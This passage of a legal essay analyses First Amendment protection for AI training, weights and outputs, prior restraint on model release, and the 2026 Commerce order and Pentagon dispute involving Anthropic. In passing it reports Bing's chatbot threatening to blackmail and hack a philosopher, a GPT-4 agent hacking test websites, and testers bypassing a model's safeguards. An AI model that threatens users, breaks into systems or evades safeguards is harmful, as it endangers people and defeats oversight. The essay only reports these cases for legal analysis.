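A paper that explains how to train a model is speech under every approach described here. The Second Circuit noted that courts protect scientific expression as well as political and artistic expression, and that even dry technical information qualifies. In *Bernstein*, the government at first demanded a licence for the academic paper as well as the programs. Fletcher thought the English instructions for Snuffle, essentially a translation of the source code, were if anything closer to the core of what the First Amendment protects than the code itself. Despite his doubts about weights, Rozenshtein distinguishes them from academic research and the readable source code that developers use to build models.

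The First Amendment covers papers but does not protect every paper from restriction. Several courts have held that instructions for committing crimes fall outside the First Amendment, and in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. But a state that restricted a paper would have to defend a direct restriction on speech. To stop publication in advance on security grounds, it would have to prove that serious harm was certain and immediate.

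The First Amendment claim for training source code is weaker than the claim for papers and stronger than the claim for weights, though closer to that for papers. *Junger* plainly covers source code. In the Third Circuit, the code's publisher would have to explain who reads it and what they learn. That should be easy for code that accompanies a published experiment and harder for a finished product that customers run without reading the code. Researchers often post a paper, the training code and the weights together. A court following Krause would examine each separately, as she did when she distinguished text files about gun laws from files that might run a printer, so the weights would not be protected just because the paper was.

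## Is what an AI system produces protected speech, and whose?

A court could decide that the First Amendment does not cover model weights, because people cannot read them, and still have to decide whether it covers the essays, jokes and instructions that a model produces. Those outputs look like speech, but no person wrote them, and constitutional rights belong to people. Anyone who challenges a law on AI outputs therefore has to show whose rights it infringes. The candidates are the developer who shaped the model, the user who asked the question, anyone who wants to read the answer and, on one view, the AI system itself.

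### Why safety laws depend on the answer

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that effective safety laws have to regulate outputs. Engineers do not understand weights well enough for a legislature to require safe ones, and no rule about training data would guarantee a safe model. Regulators can only let a developer train the model, test what it produces, and attach consequences to the results, such as a fine or a ban on release. Somebody has to read an answer to tell whether it explains how to make a toxin, so if outputs are fully protected speech, such a law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny.

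Salib accepts that a law penalizing only the worst outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive strict scrutiny. He thinks it would be too narrow to work, because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He wants a buffer zone, in which the law also applies when a model helps someone make tear gas or rat poison, since that suggests a user could get it to help with something worse. A buffer zone might fail strict scrutiny because it restricts speech that is not very dangerous in itself.

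He overstates how much depends on outputs. Several of SB 1047's duties, such as protecting weights from theft, had nothing to do with a model's outputs. In a testing scheme, the rat-poison answer is only evidence, and the law restricts the model's release. But a ban on release would also deprive the public of the model's harmless answers, so a court would still have to ask whether anyone has a right to them.

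### The system itself

Of the possible holders of speech rights in AI output, the AI system itself is the easiest to rule out. In 2016, however, the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that existing doctrine posed surprisingly few obstacles to free-speech rights for a sufficiently advanced AI. Their best precedent was the corporation, which is not human but can claim First Amendment rights. They added that an AI could contribute ideas to public debate and, if it developed desires or emotions, might have a moral interest in its own autonomy.

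Salib replies that all of this is already true of Belgians, yet the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. The comparison to corporations also fails, because courts give corporations speech rights to protect the people who make them up. The only federal appeals court to consider an animal's free-speech rights ruled in 1983 that Blackie, a talking cat, was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Sunstein likewise thinks today's AI has no more rights than a toaster.

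*AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces Massaro and Norton's position to two concerns: the value of speech to listeners and the danger of government suppression. Both concerns support the case for readers' rights without requiring the machine to have rights.

### The developer

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher because people at both shape the output without writing it themselves. The publisher hires reporters and sets procedures, while the AI company selects training data, fine-tunes the model with human feedback and adds safeguards. A speaker on a FIRE podcast made a similar point, saying that freedom of the press belongs to Benjamin Franklin, who operates the printing press, and not to the machine.

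*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), the TechFreedom paper that applies *Moody* to AI companies, gives an example from early 2024, when Google's image generator, Gemini, was producing Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared if the pictures had not expressed choices that Google controlled.

The best precedent for developers is probably *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not make the private organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade include a gay group, even though they had let in almost everyone else and had no single message. A developer can argue that it, too, may present a mix of views.

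Salib objects that developers are not trying to say anything in particular. He contrasts a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech, and the designer of *Papers, Please* made sure that even its random events supported a point about tyranny. A language model, however, is meant to handle any subject. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though its engineers presumably knew nothing about them. Fine-tuning can give a model values or a style, but Salib compares this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her son to be kind and he tells his Aunt Jennifer that he loves her, the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer.

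Some justices share the doubt. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful, and a federal judge in Florida relied on her question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Barthold responds that Jackson Pollock did not know where his paint would land either. But Pollock could look at the finished canvas before exhibiting it, while a developer never sees most of its model's answers.

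Salib's analogy also has a weakness, because a developer can rewrite a model's opinions overnight and sell the result to millions of people, and no parent can do that with a child. The strength of the developer's First Amendment claim probably depends on the output. A state that ordered a chatbot to praise the governor would be overriding the developer's choice about the product's outlook, like the choice Google made when it changed Gemini. A company that had tried to stop its model from giving out nerve-agent recipes would have trouble claiming that a recipe the model gave out anyway was the company's own message. A developer that advertises an "uncensored" model has a claim of intermediate strength, because it has chosen to allow every answer without choosing any particular one.

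### The user

People also use AI to prepare their own speech. Sunstein treats the system as the person's instrument, so in his view a ban on certain outputs restricts the person who asked for them. Volokh relies on appeals court decisions that protect a right to film the police in public. Someone who is filming is not yet speaking but needs the recording to speak later, and a chatbot's draft may serve the same purpose.

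Salib would protect the user's prompt and the user's later decision to publish the answer, but not the answer at the moment the model produces it. He makes an exception for cases where the software merely copies out the user's own words. In his example, Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's, because Amber only asked for a poem. If Amber then chants the poem in the street, the chant is Amber's speech.

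*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying protection to AI content removes human agency from a new form of communication. Salib's distinction answers part of that objection, because users could still ask for and publish whatever they liked. But a right to publish a draft does little for users if the state can stop the tool from writing it. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on ink and paper for a similar reason, even though the tax left newspapers free to print what they wished.

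Salib does accept that AI can be a tool for speech, and that restrictions on such tools should face intermediate scrutiny. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, would give AI tools the same full protection as the internet and social media. The two sides therefore disagree more about how hard users' rights are to override than about whether users have them.

Salib cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986) to show that a rule about dangerous outputs could get the easier test. The Supreme Court upheld zoning limits on adult cinemas and treated them as content-neutral because they aimed to prevent crime in the neighbourhood, even though officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply them. Salib would say the same of limits on weapon instructions, which aim to prevent deaths. The analogy is shaky because the Court has since said that listeners'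 reactions to speech are not side effects of this kind, and a weapon recipe does harm only when somebody reads and follows it.

### The listener

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson suggest that courts may never need to settle what rights developers have, because users' rights, including the right to listen, could be enough. Readers can learn facts from a text or weigh its arguments whatever its source. Aristotle and Machiavelli have no constitutional rights, but a ban on their books would still violate the rights of living readers. If the right belongs to the reader, it does not matter that no human meant what a chatbot said. A law that stops a chatbot from producing an answer deprives the reader of that answer, just as a book ban deprives the reader of the book, so the state would have to justify both laws in the same way.

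The best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of *Peking Review*, but federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights.

A state might reply that people have a right only to whatever chatbots are lawfully able to say. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that held him responsible for an obscene book whether or not he knew its contents. A bookseller under that threat would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would have less to read. An AI company facing penalties for bad answers might likewise make its model refuse many good ones.

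One objection is that listeners' rights cover only speech, and that speech requires someone's intention. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares an AI output to the crash of a falling tree, which does not become speech just because somebody hears it. But AI models differ from trees because, as Volokh points out, developers design and train them to produce content that people understand.

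Salib's reply is stronger because it does not depend on what counts as speech. He accepts that chatbots can offer scientific hypotheses and political arguments, and that readers benefit from them much as they would from a foreign professor's lecture. But he argues, relying on two cases, that courts protect listening only weakly when the speaker has no rights.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the government refused him a visa under a law aimed at advocates of world communism. The Supreme Court agreed the academics had First Amendment interests at stake, but ruled against them because the attorney general had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court upheld a California rule that stopped reporters from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews.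 Officials said press attention had turned some inmates into celebrities and caused discipline problems. Salib concludes that the state needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict AI outputs, and that preventing chemical attacks easily qualifies.

Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* much more narrowly, as a case about a nation's power to exclude foreigners. Salib responds with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court strongly protected a foreign union organizer whom the government wanted to deport. Both cases concerned immigration, so Salib thinks the difference must be that the organizer had speech rights of his own. But the difference could also be that the organizer already lived in the United States, since courts have long given Congress more freedom to refuse entry than to remove residents. *Pell* does not settle the question either, because judges defer to prison officials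 on many subjects.

Salib also has to explain *Lamont*, which he describes as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves to the government. That was part of the problem, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's rights and did not ask whether the Chinese publisher had any. Sunstein and Barthold therefore seem to have the better reading of the cases, though all those cases involved human authors. The Supreme Court has never decided how much the First Amendment protects a reader's right to receive text that no human wrote.

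The disagreement matters less for political censorship. Sunstein imagines a law that lets chatbots praise the president but not criticize him, and concludes it would violate users' rights. Salib also doubts that *Kleindienst* would generally allow the government to single out a viewpoint. They disagree mainly about dangerous but nonpolitical information, which is what most safety laws cover.

### Outputs that act

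An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software. Much of its output is text, but some of that text is commands that another program executes, for example to delete a file or buy a plane ticket. In 2013, when scholars were arguing about search engines, the law professor Tim Wu drew a useful distinction between machines that say something and machines that do something, much as the *Corley* court distinguished a recipe from a program.

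The theories that might protect a chatbot's answer apply poorly to a command, because the developer has no audience, the user is getting a job done rather than preparing to speak, and no reader receives an idea. Even Barthold, who defends AI speech more broadly than most, accepts that agents might become so remote from human input that nobody's editorial rights are involved. He would still protect the audience, and claims a right to watch the conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That claim is consistent with treating answers and commands differently, because people who watch agents talk are receiving information.

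Whether a law restricts speech or regulates conduct depends on the kind of output, and one agent may produce both. If a user tells an agent to write to a senator, a law about what the letter may say restricts the user's speech. If the same agent orders a refrigerator, a law that requires human approval for large purchases regulates a transaction, even though the order form contains words. Some outputs are both speech and conduct. An email that tricks a hospital clerk into revealing a password gives the clerk false information and is also a step in a break-in.

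### One software flaw, two readings

Suppose a hospital's booking system has a flaw that lets anyone who types a specially written line into the login page see patients' records. A state forbids AI systems to explain how to exploit flaws in hospital software until the software's maker has fixed them. A user asks a chatbot how this flaw works.

On the reading that Volokh and Barthold favour, the user has a right to hear the answer, and the law is content-based because it singles out a subject. The state could show a compelling interest in protecting patients. It would have more trouble explaining why a chatbot may not give information that a security blog may publish, or why the ban covers students and the hospital's own engineers. The state could still win, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld a ban on giving expert advice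 to foreign terrorist groups. But that ban covered people who knowingly helped listed organizations, whereas a chatbot usually answers without any information about who is asking.

On Salib's reading, the state needs only a legitimate reason for its law or, if the chatbot counts as a tool for speech, an important interest that the law reasonably fits. The state would probably win, but Salib advises legislators to restrict only answers that give material help with an attack and to leave general educational answers alone.

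Suppose instead that the user tells an agent to get into the hospital's system. The agent finds the flaw, sends the line to the server and copies the records. The line may be the same one that the chatbot quoted in its explanation. Both readings give the same result, because a law against breaking into computers regulates what the agent did, not what anyone learned from it. Even much older models could carry out such intrusions. Salib describes a test from early 2024 in which an assistant based on GPT-4, told only to hack a set of websites, exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities at an average cost of about $10 per site.

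A working attack program that a chatbot writes and gives to a user is harder to classify. It does nothing until the user runs it, and a student might want to study it. *Junger* would support treating the program as speech, while a court following *Defense Distributed* would ask for evidence that this user wanted to read it.

A law's wording can also blur the distinction between acting and explaining. A ban on using an agent to break into a computer system doesn't restrict explanations of security flaws. But a requirement that models be incapable of breaking in may force the developer to remove the knowledge a model needs to explain those flaws, which would again give readers grounds to object that the law denies them information.

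### Speech that is unprotected whoever produces it

Even if the First Amendment fully protected AI outputs, it would not protect those that fall into the unprotected categories of speech. Most of these categories depend partly on what someone knew or intended, which is often unclear when an AI produced the words.

| Category | What the government must generally show | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
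| Incitement | The words were directed to producing imminent lawless action and were likely to produce it | Perhaps nobody intended the crime, and a weapon recipe may go unused for months |
| True threats | The words conveyed a serious intent to commit violence, and the speaker at least consciously ignored the risk that people would take them that way | A chatbot may threaten a user without anyone at the company expecting it |
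| Fraud | Someone knowingly lied about an important fact in order to mislead, and the victim relied on it | A model may invent a fact that no person knows to be false |
| Speech integral to crime | The words were part of committing a crime, such as soliciting a murder or offering illegal goods | An answer may help a criminal whose purpose nobody at the company shared |

AI changes little when a person supplies the intent. Someone who has a chatbot write threats and then sends them to a neighbour can be punished like any other author of threats. The legal question is harder when no person intended the output. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, though no one at Microsoft had intended it to.

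Sunstein would distinguish between stopping the speech and punishing people for it. A court could order a company to prevent unprotected outputs if the company is able to, but damages might depend on whether it had been reckless or negligent. Volokh shows how a company might acquire the knowledge needed for liability in a libel case. Once someone tells the company that its chatbot keeps repeating a particular falsehood about them, it can no longer claim ignorance.

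Salib thinks Sunstein makes this sound too easy, since the government may be unable to prove the required state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court explained that whether words are a threat depends on what they convey, not on what the speaker was thinking. It still required proof of recklessness so that fear of punishment would not silence lawful speakers. Salib argues that the government may discourage speech by a machine because the machine has no rights. But the penalty would fall on the company, which might respond by making its chatbot refuse to write dialogue for a crime novel. The Court had the same worry about booksellers in *Smith*. Incitement is different because intent is part of what makes it unprotected.

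These categories also leave out much of what safety laws are meant to prevent. Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, without saying why, and the chatbot explains. Its answer does not urge anyone to commit a crime, threaten anyone or contain a lie, and it may not be part of a criminal plan. When courts have denied protection to instructions for crime, they have usually had evidence that a person meant to help criminals. A legislature could not solve the problem by banning AI systems from producing any unprotected speech. Sunstein thinks such a law might be unconstitutionally vague, because First Amendment doctrine is too complicated for a criminal statute to incorporate in full.

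## Could the government license, restrict or stop the development and release of models?

Much dangerous advice doesn't fit any category of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, so some legislators would rather regulate models before anyone can use them. They could cap the computing power used in training, require approval before release, or forbid developers to publish dangerous weights. No court has yet ruled on such a law for AI. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide, but that episode ended without a judgment.

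### Prior restraint and licensing

When publishing requires permission, an official can silence a speaker just by delaying, and the public never learns what it missed. Someone who faces punishment only after publishing has already reached the public and can defend the speech in court. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper, though it accepted that the government could stop the press from revealing when troopships would sail in wartime. In 1971, the Nixon administration asked the Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

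Licensing systems can survive First Amendment challenges if they have safeguards. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a board must act within a short, fixed time, that to stop a film it must go to court and prove its case, and that the court must rule promptly. In a 1971 case about customs seizures of obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave officials 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it.

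Courts are more lenient toward permit requirements that have nothing to do with content. Chicago required a permit for any event of more than 50 people in its parks, and in 2002 the Court upheld the system even though it lacked the *Freedman* procedures. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge review their decisions. An Ohio city's permit rule for newspaper vending boxes had failed that test in 1988 because the mayor could set any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable."

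However, the *Freedman* Court also required the censor to prove that the First Amendment did not protect the film. Even an AI agency that acted quickly and fairly would need a sufficient reason to refuse permission for protected speech.

### A cap on training compute

Suppose Congress forbids any training run of more than 10^27 operations, whatever the model is for. If training and weights fall outside the First Amendment, a court would apply rational-basis review. The cap would stand, because Congress could plausibly believe that bigger runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Users might object that the cap denies them the answers those models would have given. The government could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. Readers lost a bookstore, but the state was responding to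 conduct unrelated to books.

If the First Amendment does cover training and weights, the cap is still content-neutral, and the *O'Brien* test applies. Preventing mass casualties is an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, so the dispute would be over whether the cap restricts more than necessary. A developer would say that most large models are harmless and that the government could test them instead. The government would answer that nobody can test a model before it exists, and that the developer may train as many smaller models as it likes. A cap supported by good evidence would probably survive. It would be more vulnerable if Congress set it below the size of models that people already rely on. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri suburb's ban on nearly all signs at private homes, a content-neutral rule that closed off an entire medium.

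### Approval before release

The second law requires a federal agency to test each model above a certain size and to refuse approval if the model gives substantial help in making biological weapons or breaking into critical computer systems. Mark and Scher (2025) examine such a scheme in *Governing AI R&D*. Both think approval rules are sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They take their examples from federal agencies that certify aircraft designs, review drugs in stages, and license the construction and then the operation of nuclear reactors.

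If the First Amendment does not cover model weights, a licensing law would be an ordinary product-approval scheme, and the main obstacles would come from administrative law. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine courts do not let agencies claim sweeping powers from vague, old statutes. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow to keep up with AI.

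If the First Amendment covers model weights, requiring government approval in advance is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect the requirement to survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, since a licensing scheme gives applicants procedural protections. That seems a little optimistic, because much depends on what the agency checks. Inspecting a developer's defences against theft is like issuing a park permit. Reading a model's answers about nerve agents is closer to what Maryland's film censors did, unless courts accept Salib's argument that such a rule targets the effects of the answers rather than their content.

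Careful drafting could help the statute a good deal. Congress could publish the tests and passing scores, set a deadline, and make the agency go to court to block a release. A standard like "unreasonable risk" would leave officials much more room to favour one company over another. The deadline might be a problem for safety, since a thorough evaluation could need more time than courts allow censors. Still, the federal government has already considered a period in the permitted range. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence.

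### A ban on publishing dangerous weights

The third law makes it a crime to publish the weights of a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The statute names the tests that determine whether a model can do this. If weights are not speech, the law resembles a limit on selling explosives, and a developer's best constitutional argument would be that its wording is too vague.

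If the First Amendment covers model weights, the result depends on whether a judge sees the law as a ban on a device, like the DVD-decryption program DeCSS, or as a ban on a topic. A court would apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban on a device, and the government would have a strong case because nobody can recall published weights and the developer could still sell access with safeguards in place. If the court saw the law as a ban on a topic, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that the ban did not cover models that offer no more help than a textbook. The government would also struggle if equally capable weights were already circulating. In the 1979 hydrogen-bomb case, it dropped its suit against *The Progressive* magazine after a newspaper printed similar information.

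How the government enforced the ban would matter too. An order forbidding a particular developer to publish would be a prior restraint, while a prosecution after publication usually would not. But a prosecution would come too late to retrieve the file. To stop a release beforehand, the government would need evidence about that model strong enough to meet something like *Near*'s troopship exception.

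A compute cap is the least targeted of these laws. If the First Amendment covers model weights, a cap is probably also the easiest to defend, because officials can apply it without examining what information a model contains. A law aimed more precisely at dangerous information restricts less but is more likely to count as content-based.

### National-security evidence in *TikTok v. Garland*

Much of the evidence for these laws would consist of predictions. The Supreme Court's most useful recent decision on such evidence is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. TikTok and some of its users sued.

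The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because one of the government's reasons, keeping Americans' personal data from China, had nothing to do with what the videos said. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices answered that legislators may act on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used the company to get the data, and they cited China's long record of collecting information about Americans. They also deferred to the government's view that it could not police a promise by TikTok to protect the data, and upheld the law without dissent.

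The same approach would help a law on AI models. A legislature would not need to wait for a catastrophe if tests showed that models could do most of what causing one would require. The evidence on cyberattacks is already fairly concrete. HSF Kramer cites reports that Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Predictions that a superintelligent system would escape control would rest on longer chains of inference.

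But *TikTok* is a limited precedent. The Court emphasised that its ruling was narrow, and foreign control of the company was central to it. The Court relied on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed, and applied intermediate scrutiny. In the Pentagon Papers case, where the government wanted to stop publication altogether, official predictions of harm were not enough. The same evidence of danger could therefore be enough to justify a compute cap but not a restriction on a research paper.

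### Classified research

The government could also try to keep the science behind dangerous models secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret as soon as someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Mark and Scher conclude that a similar scheme for AI would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that misaligned AI posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, a much harder standard to meet than the one they expect for model approval.

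They think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, much as a skyscraper's plans can have both expressive and purely structural parts. Their distinction between the two schemes is sensible, because a secrecy rule would apply to the algorithms, which have the better claim to protection. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than its age suggests, because few courts have considered whether secrecy rules for private research are constitutional. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid such cases because a trial might reveal more secrets.

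Scientists can withhold their own results without raising a First Amendment issue. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

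In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially its Mythos model with safeguards for public use. On June 10 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks. Two days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

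HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

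The letter cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce had already used such "is informed" letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, this letter was broader than earlier ones because it covered citizens of every foreign country.

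It was also doubtful whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. A customer types a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export under the rules, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens Commerce's likely argument that access amounts to a transfer because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled "technology", although this would not obviously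 justify cutting off every answer.

On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but said nothing about exempting Fable. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic never challenged the order in court.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It dropped the suit once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers complained that an agency could switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

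### What the courts left open

No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, whether the order was a prior restraint, or whether it infringed the rights of anyone who used Fable. A future order could also end without a ruling on these questions. The shutdown lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first ruling, and a developer that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggested that other businesses might also do better by cooperating than by suing.

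The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, objected to the order on free-speech grounds. It argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns about code, ideas and technical knowledge as those controls did. It also objected that Commerce had acted without clear standards, and that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review.

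EFF's stronger argument is about the lack of standards. If the First Amendment covered the restricted activity, the letter would look very hard to defend as a licensing system, because it has no public criteria and no deadline for granting a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies, though challengers could still bring constitutional claims. The objection in *Bernstein* to unchecked official discretion would then apply almost word for word.

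The argument that code is speech fits the facts less well, because Anthropic was not publishing code. Fable's users wanted its answers, so their claim would depend on a listener's right. Foreigners abroad could not assert one, but foreigners living in the United States generally can, and the order covered many of them. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable, so the government would say that they lost access because of how Anthropic ran its service. A court might answer that officials who gave the company 90 minutes could have foreseen that Americans would lose access too.

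### Retaliation

Even if weights and training are not speech, the government may not restrict a model to punish its developer for speaking. Anthropic made that argument in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and both sides began to argue in public. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain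 risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic filed two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and a different court hears challenges under each.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
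| What Anthropic challenged | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the risk designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25, 2026: for the government, 2 to 1 |

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

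Lin found evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation relied on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the company passed security checks, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law for compelling production from companies essential to national defence. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from someone else.

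The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered authorized. The judges disagreed mostly about the statute. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to include open acts without any hostile purpose. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the majority had treated a contractor's willingness to enforce its own contract as a security risk.

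The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. This distinction has some merit. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued months earlier that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech. But the same post called the officials' remarks about a "woke company" and its "sanctimonious rhetoric" close to admissions that speech was part of the reason. The contract dispute explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but it explains much less well why the government told every other agency to stop, or why contractors had to cut ties even on civilian work.

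On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems.

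Neither case has settled whether designing a model is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute joined, argued that Claude's design and safeguards are protected expression. Lin did not need to decide this because Amodei's essays and statements were obviously speech.

A retaliation claim against the Fable order would have been harder to win. Anthropic could have pointed out that comparable models were not controlled and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government had a specific report about a security flaw, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. It also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests its concern was not limited to Anthropic. Published tests would also help a future licensing agency defend against such a claim, because an agency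 that refuses a license to a vocal critic must be able to show that it would have refused anyone with the same results.

### Vagueness, due process and interstate commerce

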